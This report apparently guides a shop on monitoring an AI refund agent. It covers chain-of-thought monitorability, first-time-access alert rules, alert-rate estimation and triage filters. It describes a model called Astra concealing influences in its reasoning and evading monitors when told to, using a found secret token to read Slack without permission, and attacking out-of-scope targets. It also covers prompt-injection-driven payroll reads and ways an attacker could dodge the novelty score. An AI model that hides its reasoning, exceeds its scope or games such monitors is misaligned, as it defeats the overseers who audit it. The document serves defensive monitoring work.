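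OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise breaks security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is relevant to how often harm occurs, but the losses in the table above appeared without any such instruction. OpenAI also found that Astra can do many more tasks with its reasoning switched off than earlier models could. This weakens METR's argument, which covers only behaviour that requires written reasoning, because Astra seems to need written reasoning less.

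Training a model against its reasoning text, for example by penalising signs of misbehaviour there, can make the text less informative, because the model may stop writing about the misbehaviour but continue it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra.

Changes in how models are built could have a similar result. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until people can't read a model's reasoning steps at all. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

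In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind use one model to rate whether a person could follow another model's reasoning, and whether that reasoning contains everything the person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models of the time received high ratings for their reasoning on difficult benchmarks. The researchers say these ratings don't replace tests with models trying to evade detection. Astra's results also suggest that a good score for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

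### What applies to summaries and stated rationales

Nearly all of these experiments used the full chain of thought, but if the shop uses a hosted model, it has only a reasoning summary and the stated rationale. Li and colleagues treat summaries and explanations for users as separate kinds of evidence and leave them to future work. There also appears to be no direct test of the rationales that agents write in tool calls, although one may exist.

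The discouraging results apply to summaries more readily than the encouraging ones do. If the full reasoning doesn't mention the planted instruction, the summariser has no mention of it to pass on. But even if METR's detector can recognise a hidden hint from long, rambling reasoning, it might not be able to do so from a two-sentence summary. Li and colleagues note that a summary may remove hesitation, changes of mind and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

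A stated rationale is part of the model's output, and the evidence on whether outputs are faithful is mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026), a review and test of reasoning models, cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than its visible output. METR suggests that outputs may look more faithful on average because developers train them to be informative. It adds that they could be more deceptive in extreme cases, because the same training teaches models to control what they write. In one of OpenAI's tests, a patient's opinion influenced answers to health questions. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, while Astra's reasoning tended to hide the influence, so the output can be the better source, at least for that model.

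| Finding | Reasoning summary | Stated rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Models omit influences on their answers | very likely applies | probably applies, rate unknown |
| Complex plans show up in the reasoning | applies only if the summariser keeps them | may not apply, since the field holds a sentence or two |
| Monitors do better with reasoning than with actions alone | plausible, no direct test | plausible, no direct test |
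| Astra's reasoning has become less informative | probably applies | unclear |

The shop can run its own hint test on a copy of the system. It could prepare 200 tickets about missing invoices and put the name of a harmless file in half of them. Suppose the agent opens the file for 60 of the 100 tickets that name it and for none of the others, so the name in the ticket must have influenced those 60 reads. If the rationale or the source-step field points to the ticket in 45 of them, the agent discloses this kind of influence 75% of the time. The figure wouldn't necessarily hold for a malicious instruction, which might tell the model not to mention it, but it would be a better estimate than one from a mathematics test.

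### The reasons people enter

Many hospital record systems let staff override the normal permissions if they state why, since a doctor may need the record of a patient who isn't formally hers. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such overrides. Staff used them too often for them to count as exceptions. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was huge and many of the reasons were standard phrases or uninformative.

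A hospital in Buenos Aires had similar trouble with a different system. Alassia, Benítez and colleagues (2015), in *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, analysed 20.5 million accesses over a year. In 15% of them, staff didn't meet the rules for automatic access and had to pick a reason from a list or write their own. Of the written reasons, 52% were nonsense or abbreviations of uncertain meaning. In the second half of the year, fewer people wrote anything. The researchers think many had switched to "patient under my care", which took only two clicks. They couldn't check whether that reason was true.

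Typing nonsense saves a language model no effort, so the refund agent's rationales will nearly always be grammatical and relevant, but that doesn't necessarily make them better evidence. An auditor in Buenos Aires could see immediately that half of the written reasons were useless, whereas a fluent sentence that fits every call can be mistaken for an explanation.

The hospital could use the reasons to improve its rules, though not as proof of innocence. About 43% of the written ones came from three groups that the rules had overlooked: nutrition staff, people handling referrals and the billing department. Similarly, if the refund agent often writes that it needs delivery records to settle a claim, the shop learns something about the permissions the job requires, even if it can't rely on any single sentence.

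### How much a reason should change the odds

A reason is evidence of harm only to the extent that it is more common in harmful accesses than in harmless ones. For a text $T$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid T)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid T)} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(T \mid \text{harmful})}{P(T \mid \text{harmless})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that among first-time accesses there is one harmful case, such as a prompt injection or a deliberate breach of scope, for every 240 harmless ones. Suppose also that the agent gives an innocent reason in 98% of harmless and 60% of harmful accesses, and admits to exceeding its scope in 0.1% of harmless and 40% of harmful ones. All these figures are invented. For 24,100 first-time accesses they mean:

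| | Harmful | Harmless | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-time accesses | 100 | 24,000 | 0.41% |
| With an innocent reason | 60 | 23,520 | 0.25% |
| With an admission | 40 | 24 | 62.5% |

An innocent reason has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.98, or about 0.61. It moves the odds from 1 to 240 to about 1 to 392, which would hardly affect a decision. An admission has a ratio of 400 and moves the same starting odds to 5 to 3. The ratios differ because harmless accesses almost always come with an innocent reason and almost never with an admission. The agent is equally truthful in both rows.

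The probability of harm depends most on the 0.1% figure. If reviewers interpreted admissions loosely and found them in 1% of harmless accesses, there would be 240 false admissions beside the 40 real ones, and the probability of harm would fall to 14%. A detector with the error rates that METR measured would flag 99 of the 100 harmful accesses, compared with 40 for a search for admissions, but it would also flag 912 harmless ones, so about 10% of its flags would be right.

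A less forthcoming model changes the picture in another way. Suppose that an upgrade reduces admissions from 40% of harmful accesses to 4%, and that the other 96% now come with innocent reasons. An innocent reason then leaves the probability of harm at 0.41%, so it has no value as evidence at all. The few remaining admissions still deserve attention, but a fall in their number would tell the shop nothing about whether the agent had become safer. (The invented figures also leave no room for harmful accesses with an empty or unclear reason, which a real estimate would have to include.)

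### Weighing innocent reasons and admissions

An innocent reason should never be enough to close an alert, but it can give the reviewer a claim to check, and checking the claim can change the odds of harm far more than reading it. Suppose she looks up whether an invoice really is missing, and that this claim is false in 2% of the harmless accesses with an innocent reason and 30% of the harmful ones. A false claim would raise the probability of harm from 0.25% to 3.7%, and a true one would lower it to 0.18%.

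The check has to use something the model didn't write. Psychologists had the same doubt about people who think aloud while solving problems. They compared what people said with an independent record of what they did, as *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) recounts. For the refund agent, that record includes the order database, the original ticket and the bucket's own log. A summary that agrees with the stated rationale adds little evidence, because both come from the same response. If a reviewer found an admission in each and treated them as independent, she would multiply the odds by 400 twice and get a probability of 99.8% instead of 62.5%.

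A true reason also doesn't give the agent authority to act. In one of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model found a service's secret token in its settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service, without asking. "Investigating duplicate notifications" would have accurately explained an action the user had not clearly permitted. Likewise, an invoice may be missing, and the refund agent may still lack the authority to look for it in the payroll bucket.

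An admission justifies prompt action, such as suspending the agent's access to the bucket, because a short interruption does little harm. It isn't enough for a final verdict, since 24 of the 64 admissions in the example come from harmless accesses. The model may have been wrong about its permissions, or may have written "this is outside my task" about a file that a manager had asked it to open. Reviewers can settle this by checking the approval record and the agent's instructions.

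Reviewers should also separate what the model considered from what it decided. They could read the following passages, all invented, before the payroll call:

| Passage in the reasoning | What it supports |
|---|---|
| "This export may contain salaries." | the model recognised the risk |
| "I could open the payroll export, or ask the customer for the order number." | the model considered opening it |
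| "Payroll is outside my task, but I'll open the export to close this ticket." | the model stated an intention to exceed its scope |

Only the third counts as an admission in the calculation, and only if the log shows that the agent then opened the file. Models routinely list options they don't take. In OpenAI's coding tests, monitors wrongly flagged GPT-5.6 Sol for cheating because its reasoning included shortcuts it had tried and then reversed. If the shop counted every option an agent considered as an admission, it would raise the 0.1% that the calculation depends on.

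Conversely, a mention of the rules in the recorded reasoning doesn't show that the model followed them. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises and examined a group of runs in which it was more likely to go out of bounds. OpenAI reports that Astra considered the limits of its task in every one of these runs and still often attacked targets outside those limits. The line "I should stay within the refund task" therefore shows that the model knew the limit, but the reviewer has to look at the next call to find out whether the model respected it.

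## Setting alerts for first-time access to a resource

A reviewer can weigh the refund agent's reason only if something has drawn her attention to the call. The rule for raising a first-time access alert fits in a few lines:

```
for each access, in order of time:
    place = the bucket in the normalised resource name
    key   = (agent role, place, read or write)

    if key is in the baseline and has not expired:
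        update the time it was last seen
    else if the learning period is still running:
        add key to the baseline
    else if key already has an open alert:
        add this access to that alert
    else:
        open an alert for key

when a reviewer closes an alert as harmless:
    add its key to the baseline
```

For the payroll read, the key consists of the role refund-agent-prod, the bucket shop-payroll-exports and "read". The baseline doesn't contain this key, so the rule opens an alert. If the agent opens three more payroll files that afternoon, the rule adds those reads to the same alert.

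The last two lines make the bucket familiar only after a reviewer has judged the access harmless, a condition the simplest design lacks. If an alert stays open for a month, that month's payroll reads are added to it without another notification, so the shop should send reminders about open alerts.

The shop also needs to decide how to handle refused requests. The rule in Elastic's *Microsoft Graph First Occurrence of Client Request* covers only successful requests, while Microsoft has a separate detection for agents that try and fail to reach a resource. The shop could alert on a refused request for an unfamiliar bucket but leave the bucket out of the baseline. If refused requests counted toward the baseline, an agent could make the payroll bucket familiar just by requesting it during the learning period.

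### The resource, the agent and the action

The level at which the rule compares resources has the largest effect on the number of alerts.

| Level | What is new for the refund agent | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| File | the payroll export, but also each new invoice | very little within storage |
| Folder | the payroll folder, but also each month's invoice folder | a payroll file saved in a familiar folder |
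| Bucket | the payroll bucket | a payroll file saved in the invoice bucket |
| Data class | the first payroll file in any location | a payroll file that nobody has labelled |

For databases, the equivalent of a bucket is usually a table. For web requests, it is the host, such as the courier's tracking site. On file-sharing services, anybody can publish a page under the same host, so the rule should also include the account or folder.

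The shop can check for first-time access at several levels at once. It could mark new files in the log without alerting anyone and open alerts only for new buckets and data classes. An investigator could still search for every file that was new to the agent on a given day. Microsoft's security monitoring product, Sentinel, similarly marks unusual activity and keeps the marks searchable even when no alert fires.

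The rule must also specify for whom the resource is new. Microsoft's Sentinel reference lists one flag for a user's first access to a resource and another for the first access by anyone in the organisation, both with a 180-day baseline. Other flags mark resources that the user, the user's peers or the organisation rarely access. Payroll staff routinely open the payroll bucket, so a rule with a baseline for the whole shop would not flag the refund agent's read. The wider baseline is more useful for web hosts, because a host that nobody in the shop has contacted before deserves attention whichever agent contacts it.

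The baseline should list reads and writes separately. The refund agent reads the order table all day, so a baseline that combined the two would miss the first time it changed a row there. Some rules cover only writes. For example, Datadog's *Detect Anomalous Activity in Your Environment With New Value–based Detection Rules* describes a rule that alerts when a cloud account first performs a write in a new region, which can reveal an intruder who is about to run up a large computing bill. The shop needs alerts for first-time reads as well as writes, because the payroll incident was a read.

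### Agents that exist for one ticket

Many harnesses start a new agent for each task and stop it afterwards. Suppose the shop handles 150 tickets a day this way, and each agent accesses six buckets and tables. If every agent had its own baseline and no learning period, the rule would raise 900 alerts a day. With a week-long learning period, the rule would raise none, because each agent would finish within minutes.

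The key should therefore be something that outlasts the ticket, usually the agent's role or job, since all the short-lived agents that process refunds should need the same resources. Microsoft manages both individual agent identities and "blueprints" for them, and a blueprint would be a sensible key. A sub-agent's key can combine its parent's job with its own, so that a search helper working for the refund agent does not share an access history with one working for the finance team.

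Version numbers such as "configuration 41" make poor keys, because every edit to the agent's instructions would start an empty baseline. Model names have the same problem. KQL Search's *OpenAI*, from a public catalogue of queries for Microsoft's monitoring products, looks for new combinations of user, model and tool. With that query, every tool would count as new for every user on the day the shop switched models. The customer also makes a poor key, because most refund tickets come from somebody who has not contacted the shop in months. The version, model and customer still belong in the alert, because they can help a reviewer explain it.

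A key can also be too broad by accident. Another query in the catalogue looks for new tools and groups accesses by the agent's name. It puts all agents without a name in one group, so once one of them has used a tool, the query no longer treats that tool as new for the others. The shop should treat a missing role as an error in the log and fix it.

### Baseline length, learning period and repeats

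With a short baseline window, the rule soon treats occasional work as new. Elastic's *New terms rules* describes 14 days as a balance between coverage and computing load, and warns that windows of one to seven days may produce more false alarms. For very rare events, Elastic suggests 30 to 90 days, though this makes searches slower. It advises teams to start with a long window and shorten it later.

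A longer baseline takes more computing when a rule searches the old logs again on every run. The rule above stores one date per key, so even a 180-day baseline would take the shop very little computing. A better reason to limit the baseline is that jobs change. If the refund agent read payroll data for a legitimate reason during a project in March, a 180-day baseline would let it read that data again in August without an alert.

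During the learning period, the rule records new resources without sending alerts. Datadog's *New Value* allows a learning period of up to 30 days, or none. Coralogix's *New value alerts* allows between one minute and one week. If a team leaves this setting off, Coralogix still applies a learning period as long as the alert's own window, up to seven days. A team that expects alerts on the first day could easily overlook this.

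Some rules require a minimum amount of activity, as well as a minimum amount of time, before they alert. A query listed on KQL Search checks whether a tool's description has changed, but only for tools that an agent has called at least ten times and first used more than three days ago. These minimums prevent a burst of alerts when a team adds a tool.

Misuse during the learning period can also become part of the baseline. If an attacker hijacked the refund agent in its first week and used it to open the payroll bucket, later access to that bucket would raise no alert. *AI Agents Are the New Detection Problem Nobody Designed For* (Chelmo, 2026), a marketing article for the security company Exabeam, argues that first-time behaviour is an especially valuable signal while baselines are still forming. First-time behaviour is also most common then, so the claim is doubtful for ordinary resources.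 It makes sense for sensitive ones, and the shop can exclude payroll, credentials and similar data from the learning period so that the first access raises an alert even on day one.

Filling the baseline from old logs may avoid the waiting time altogether. At bucket level, the refund agent's baseline has only 12 names, and somebody who knows the job can check them in a minute.

Suppressing repeated alerts keeps one event from filling the queue, but a bad setting can hide part of the event. Elastic's Microsoft Graph rule produces at most 100 alerts per run. If an agent opened 300 unfamiliar folders in five minutes, a cap like this could leave most of them without an alert. A single alert listing all 300 folders would be easier to handle and more complete.

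### Published rules

Palo Alto Networks' *An identity accessed a cloud storage for the first time* (2026) describes the published rule closest to the shop's problem. The rule is part of Cortex XDR, a security monitoring product, and works with audit logs from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. It has a training period of 30 days and an activation period of 14, which presumably means that it compares each access with the previous 30 days and can start after 14. It raises at most one alert a day for the same event. Microsoft's *Create and view rule-based anomaly alerts and alert triggers* describes a broader trigger, "Any Resource Accessed for the First Time", with a choice of 30, 60 or 90 days.

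Two others detect the first use of an operation or a tool. The rule in Datadog's *AWS ListResources executed by new principal identity* raises an alert when an account or role first asks Amazon for a list of resources. KQL Search's *Foundry* gives a query, FoundryNewToolFirstSeen, for agents on Microsoft's agent-building platform, Foundry. It compares the tools each agent used in the last hour with those it used in the previous 14 days.

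| Rule | What has to be new | Compared with | Would it flag the payroll read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex XDR, cloud storage | identity and storage resource | 30 days | yes, if the shop logs file reads |
| Entra Permissions Management, any resource | identity and resource | 30, 60 or 90 days | yes, but the product no longer exists |
| Datadog, ListResources | identity making this request | at most 30 days | no |
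| FoundryNewToolFirstSeen | agent and tool | 14 days | no |

The Microsoft trigger was part of Entra Permissions Management. In *Important change announcement*, Dadzie (2025) wrote that Microsoft would stop selling the product to new customers in April 2025 and remove existing customers on 1 November. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm, notes that it had no direct replacement, although Sentinel's flags and the agent detection in Entra ID Protection provide some of the same functions. Instructions for the trigger are still easy to find, so a team could base its plans on a product it cannot buy. The publishers of the other three rules still document them, though Datadog's rule is part of a beta feature.

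Palo Alto Networks gives its rule the severity "informational", which seems right since most first accesses have a harmless cause. But many teams never look at informational alerts, and the alert for the payroll read would arrive alongside those for the first reads of logos and price lists. The shop would have to raise the severity for buckets that hold sensitive data.

The Datadog rule would miss the read because the agent opened a file rather than listing resources. It could also raise false alarms for short-lived agents, because it identifies the caller by a field that, for temporary sessions in Amazon's logs, combines the role with a session name. If the harness names each session after its ticket, every ticket appears to come from a new caller. The shop could still use the same method by having Datadog look for new bucket names and group them by role.

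The Foundry query misses the payroll read because the agent uses the storage tool every day. It would catch a newly installed tool, which is also worth checking for, but it can miss one if a scheduled run fails. Suppose the query runs every hour and the 11:00 run fails. The 12:00 run examines calls made since 11:00 and treats everything earlier as the baseline, so a tool that the agent first used at 10:42 joins the baseline unchecked. Elastic's Microsoft Graph rule runs every five minutes but searches the last nine, which covers short delays. The algorithm above avoids the problem if it processes every record once, even those that arrive late.

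### Estimating the number of alerts

The shop can estimate how many alerts a rule will raise from a log it already has. The method comes from Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, where he credits Alan Turing with the main idea. Good imagined someone catching animals at random and asking how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. If $N$ is the number of animals caught so far and $n_1$ the number of species caught exactly once, then

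$$P(\text{next is new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) explains why this works. An access removed from the log would have been new if its resource appears nowhere in the rest. When each of the $N$ accesses is removed in turn, this is true only for the $n_1$ accesses whose resource appears exactly once in the full log, so the share of new accesses is $n_1/N$.

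For the refund agent, a 30-day baseline contains 60,000 accesses. Suppose that 240 files and three buckets appear exactly once:

| Level | $n_1$ | Chance that the next access is new | Alerts at 2,000 accesses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | 240 | 240/60,000 = 0.4% | 8 a day |
| Bucket | 3 | 3/60,000 = 0.005% | 0.1 a day, or one in ten days |

As long as the agent's workload stays the same, you can get the number of alerts a day by simply dividing $n_1$ by the number of days in the log. Here that gives 240/30 = 8 and 3/30 = 0.1.

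Good says that the method is more applicable the larger $n_1$ is, and three is very small. If the count varies as counts of independent rare events do, a count of three is compatible with a true average between about 0.6 and 8.8. The shop should therefore expect a bucket alert between every three days and every seven weeks. The file estimate is much more precise, at roughly seven to nine alerts a day.

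### Where the estimate goes wrong

The formula assumes that accesses are independent draws from a population that does not change. Agents violate both parts of this assumption.

An agent often reads a file twice in quick succession, for example to check a number. If the refund agent did this with each of the 240 rare files, no file would appear exactly once, and the formula would predict no alerts even though new files kept arriving at the same rate. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) addresses this problem for sequences in which each item depends on the one before. To test whether an item would have been new, its method removes the item's neighbours as well as the item itself. According to *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency* (2025), the worst-case error of this estimate is about as small as any method can achieve.

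In the example, this version counts both reads of each rare file, so it finds 480 new accesses among 60,000, or 16 a day. Each pair of reads triggers only one alert, so the shop again gets eight alerts a day. It can get the same result more simply by counting each file at most once per session.

Changes in the population of files are harder to correct for. The refund agent's baseline contains 3,000 different files, an average of 100 a day. If these were all invoices, with the shop creating 100 new ones each day and the agent opening each in several sessions over the following week, the rule would raise about 100 alerts a day. But few files would appear exactly once, so the formula would predict far fewer alerts. The same file counts can therefore fit very different alert rates, and the shop needs to look at the order in which the files appeared.

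### Replaying old logs

A replay runs the rule over old records as if they were arriving now. Datadog offers this as a "historical job", and for most other systems a short script is enough. The shop takes 60 days of logs, fills the baseline from the first 30, and processes the other 30 in order. No reviewer is there to close the alerts, so the script has to assume something, such as that a reviewer closes each one as harmless after a day. With invented results:

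| Level | Alerts predicted for 30 days | Alerts in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| File | 240 | 330 |
| Folder | 12 | 14 |
| Bucket | 3 | 4 |

The prediction is quite good for folders and buckets. At file level, the replay gives 90 more alerts than predicted, all from one afternoon when a supplier reissued 90 invoices under new names. The average of 11 alerts a day would be a poor guide to staffing, because most days have about eight and one day has nearly 100. Grouping new files by folder would have produced one alert instead of those 90.

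Before choosing its settings, the shop can repeat the replay with others, such as a 90-day baseline or separate entries for reads and writes. It should also insert a few invented accesses into the old records, including a read of the payroll bucket, an attempt that storage refuses, and a read under a different spelling of the bucket's name. A setting that halves the number of alerts is not an improvement if it also fails to flag the payroll read.

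### Ranking alerts by novelty

A new bucket is much more surprising than a new file. Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan, who studied the detection of intrusions in computer networks, used a score that reflects this:

$$\text{score} = \frac{t\,n}{r}$$

Here $n$ is the number of accesses in the baseline, $r$ is the number of different resources among them, and $t$ is the time since a new resource last appeared. The ratio $n/r$ is the average number of accesses per resource, which is high when an agent keeps returning to the same few. The refund agent has used 12 buckets and last used a new one 20 days ago. It has used 3,000 files, and the last new one appeared 0.1 day ago:

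| | $t$ (days) | $n$ | $r$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bucket | 20 | 60,000 | 12 | 100,000 |
| New file | 0.1 | 60,000 | 3,000 | 2 |

The numbers are meaningful only relative to each other, and the payroll bucket's is far higher than an ordinary new invoice's. The shop could not use $r/n$ as a forecast in place of Good's formula. For files, $r/n$ is 5%, or 100 alerts a day, because it counts every file that was new when the baseline was still empty.

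Including $t$ prevents a flood of high-scoring alerts. If the shop moves its invoices into several new buckets, the first one scores 100,000. A second new bucket two minutes later scores about 6, since $t$ is now only 0.0014 days and $r$ is 13. The low score is sensible when both accesses come from the same move. But the payroll bucket would also score about 6 if it were opened second, so an attacker who knew the rule could open something harmless first to lower the next score. The shop should use the score to sort alerts but never to discard them, and should handle alerts for sensitive data separately from the ranking.

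Published results for detectors of this kind also warrant caution, because researchers often tested them on simulated network traffic from 1999. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data*, compared that traffic with real traffic from a university server and found signs of artefacts in the simulation. A detector could recognise some attacks by these artefacts, which would make it look better than it is. Replaying the shop's own logs avoids such artefacts, except in the accesses that the shop inserts itself.

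### How baselines fail

A baseline can wrongly include an access because the agent made it during the learning period or because a reviewer closed the wrong alert. If agents share a baseline, one hijacked refund agent can make the payroll bucket familiar for all of them. Each entry should therefore record whether it came from the learning period or from a reviewer, and name the reviewer. If the shop later finds that an entry was wrong, it can delete the entry and replay the log from the date it was added to find the accesses that the rule missed.

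Expiry also causes repeated false alerts. If the refund agent reads a bucket of finance summaries on the first of every month, a 30-day baseline raises an alert seven times a year, once after each 31-day month. Datadog's method treats a value as familiar for at most 30 days. Some of the three buckets that appear only once in the refund agent's log may well be monthly jobs. A 45-day baseline would solve this. Where the product does not allow one, the alert should at least show when the agent last used the resource, because "last seen 31 days ago" takes a reviewer much less time than "never seen".

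When the shop moves its invoices to a new bucket, every agent that reads them triggers an alert, so whoever plans the move should add the new name to the baseline beforehand. New data under a familiar name is more dangerous. If someone copies payroll exports into the invoice bucket, the agent can read them without triggering a name-based alert. A rule on data classes would catch this if the shop labels the copied files. Some systems give each resource a permanent number, which helps distinguish a new table from a deleted one with the same name.

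Detecting harm done through resources an agent already uses requires other kinds of alert. Suppose the refund agent normally reads 300 customer records a day and one day reads 6,000. KQL Search lists a companion query that flags tools whose use over the last 24 hours is at least five times their 14-day average. It would flag this jump if the agent made a separate call for each record, but not if one call returned all 6,000. It would also miss an agent that leaked 50 records a day as part of its ordinary work.

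The order of calls may reveal some of these cases. *TraceAegis* (2025) proposes a detector that classifies an agent's sequence of tool calls as normal or abnormal, using the order of the calls and each tool's input and output. A gateway can record all of this without the agent's prompts or reasoning. If the refund agent normally reads a customer record and then issues a refund, reading the record and then sending it to an outside address would be abnormal. The shop would need enough examples of normal sequences, and an agent that handles unusual complaints may produce new normal sequences quite often.

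The rule only covers accesses that reach it. To catch reads made inside a script, the shop should also run the rule on the bucket's own log, where the role is enough to raise the alert.

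## Deciding which first-time alerts need action

At file level, the first-time rule gives the shop about 240 alerts a month for harmless accesses. Suppose there is also one harmful access a month, such as the payroll read. The precision of the alerts, meaning the share triggered by harmful accesses, is then 1/241, or about 0.4%. At ten minutes per alert, a reviewer would spend about 40 hours a month checking them all to find one harmful access, and she would probably start closing alerts without much thought long before she finished.

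A filter can shorten the queue. If it keeps a share $d$ of the harmful alerts and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d \times 1}{d \times 1 + f \times 240}$$

For a filter that keeps 90% of the harmful and 5% of the harmless alerts, the monthly averages are:

| | Harmless | Harmful | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 240 | 1 | 0.4% | 40 hours |
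| With the filter | 12 | 0.9 | 7% | 2 hours |

The filter discards one harmful access in ten, or about one every ten months, without anyone looking at it. The shop is unlikely to notice these misses. Even if the reviewer also checked 20 of the 228 discarded alerts each month, her sample would have only a 9% chance of including any given harmful one. Planting harmful accesses in old logs and counting how many the filter keeps is a better test, but still a rough one. If the filter kept 18 of 20, the true share of harmful accesses it keeps could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

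Precision alone is a poor way to judge a filter. Catching every harmful access would raise precision only from 7.0% to 7.7%, whereas halving the harmless alerts again would raise it to 13%. A team that aims for high precision will therefore be tempted to discard more alerts, and its precision figure will barely reflect the additional harmful accesses it misses.

### Sensitivity, peers and the task

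The simplest filter looks up the data class of the resource. It keeps alerts for payroll, credentials and customer records and drops those for logos and price lists. It would keep the alert for the payroll read but miss a password that somebody pasted into a product description, because the shop has labelled that file as harmless. Hospitals have long used similar rules, such as flagging staff who open the record of a relative or co-worker. Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems*, note that although such rules seem logical, researchers have done little to test how well they work.

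Another filter compares the agent with its peers. Derek Lin, chief data scientist at Exabeam, calls the many false alarms from first-time access an open secret among practitioners. *First-time Access to an Asset* (Lin, 2017) describes raising the risk score when none of a user's peers has touched the resource, and lowering the score or dropping the alert when the behaviour of similar users made the access predictable.

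The prediction works like a film recommendation. The system builds a table with a row for each user and a column for each resource, perhaps 10,000 users by 40,000 resources, and most of its cells are empty. It then fits a model that estimates the empty cells from users with similar histories. *Sharpening First-Time Access Alerts for Insider Threat Detection* (Lin, 2022) summarises tests that Lin and his colleagues published in 2017. Predictions were best when the model also used each user's department and security group. For file-sharing machines, network zones and machines that users logged in to, the filter could remove close to 50% of alerts while keeping nearly all the malicious ones. For programs that users ran, it kept only about 90% of the malicious alerts at the same setting.

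The malicious cases in this test were synthetic. For example, the researchers paired a user with a resource that neither the user nor any peer had accessed before. A filter based on peers should do well on such cases, so its near-perfect detection is weak evidence that it would catch an intruder who keeps to resources the victim or the victim's peers normally use. Real examples are hard to get, and *A Graph-based Framework for Reducing False Positives in Authentication Alerts* (Wang, Hallgren and Larson, 2024) reports the same problem for sign-ins. Even if the filter worked as well for the shop and removed half of the harmless alerts, precision would rise only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

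When a customer-service agent uses a resource for the first time, a company with only five kinds of agent can check whether another customer-service agent has used it, and doesn't need a recommendation model. The check should count only accesses that a reviewer has approved, because agents that run on the same model and read the same tickets can all follow the same planted instruction.

The most informative filter checks whether the task explains the access. Fabbri and LeFevre developed this check for hospital records in *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011). They define an explanation as a path through the hospital's database from the patient whose record was opened to the person who opened it. If Dr. Dave opened Alice's record, "Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave" is an explanation, but "Alice had an appointment with someone else" isn't, because the path never reaches Dr. Dave. Each type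 of explanation is a database query, so a computer can run it against every access.

For the refund agent, the path should run from the file back to the ticket:

```sql
SELECT a.call_id, t.ticket_id, i.invoice_id
FROM accesses a, tickets t, orders o, invoices i
WHERE a.ticket_id   = t.ticket_id
  AND t.order_id    = o.order_id
  AND o.customer_id = t.customer_id
  AND i.order_id    = o.order_id
  AND i.file_name   = a.resource
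```

When the agent opens a new invoice for the customer's order, the query returns a row and the filter drops the alert. The query returns no row for the payroll export, so that alert remains. The query also checks that the order belongs to the customer. Without that condition, an attacker could write a ticket that quotes a stranger's order number, and the filter would drop the alert for the agent's access to the stranger's invoice.

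Fabbri and LeFevre tested the idea on a week of records from the University of Michigan's hospitals, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users. Their explanations covered over 94% of all accesses. Much of that total comes from one explanation, that the same person had opened the same record before, which by definition can't explain a first access. The results for first accesses are much lower:

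| Explanations used | First accesses explained |
|---|---|
| Appointments, visits and documents linked to the user | 11% |
| Direct links, with laboratory, medication and X-ray data added | 34% |
| Links that combine two kinds of event | 51% |
| Links through groups of staff who work together | 73% |

The gains came with more false explanations. To measure these, the researchers mixed in an equal number of fake accesses that paired users and patients at random. With one level of staff grouping, adding the laboratory, medication and X-ray data reduced the share of real accesses among those explained from about 93% to 66%, or roughly one fake access for every two real ones.

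A filter that keeps 5% of the harmless alerts would have to explain 95% of harmless first accesses, well above the best result here. If the shop managed 73%, 65 harmless alerts a month would remain and precision would be about 1.4%. The shop may do better than the hospital, because each of its agents works on one ticket and the harness records which. (In a 2017 presentation that Internet2 hosts, Fabbri's company claims to filter 95–99% of accesses, but the claim does not single out first accesses.)

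Combining filters helps only if the shop decides what to do when they disagree. Suppose that two filters each keep 90% of harmful and 20% of harmless alerts, and that their errors are independent:

| The shop keeps an alert if | Harmless alerts a month | Harmful alerts kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| both filters keep it | 9.6 | 81% | 7.8% |
| either filter keeps it | 86.4 | 99% | 1.1% |

The second rule is practical for payroll data, since few of the 240 alerts will involve such files. The shop could use the first rule for everything else.

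### The order of checks for the payroll alert

The reviewer should begin with facts that the model didn't write and come to its reason later. Someone who reads "Looking for a missing invoice" first may spend the rest of the review finding support for it. For the payroll alert, she would check five things in this order:

1. **The task.** Ticket T-5518 concerns an invoice for order 80417. The query finds no link between that order and the payroll export.
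2. **The authority.** The record shows no approval, so the read broke the shop's payroll rule whatever the agent's motive, and the reviewer can no longer close the alert as harmless.
3. **The source of the file name.** The name appears in the result of the storage search at step 11. If it had also appeared in the customer's ticket, she would have strong grounds to suspect a planted instruction, since customers shouldn't know the names of payroll files.
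4. **The recorded reasoning.** She looks up whether the invoice is missing, and considers whether someone would look for one in a payroll bucket.
5. **The next calls.** The agent may have gone back to the invoice folder, opened more payroll files or sent a message to the customer.

The reviewer follows this order to reach a judgement, but she shouldn't wait for that judgement before starting containment. If the alert shows that the agent sent a message after the read, or is about to send one, she should block further messages before she starts on the ticket.

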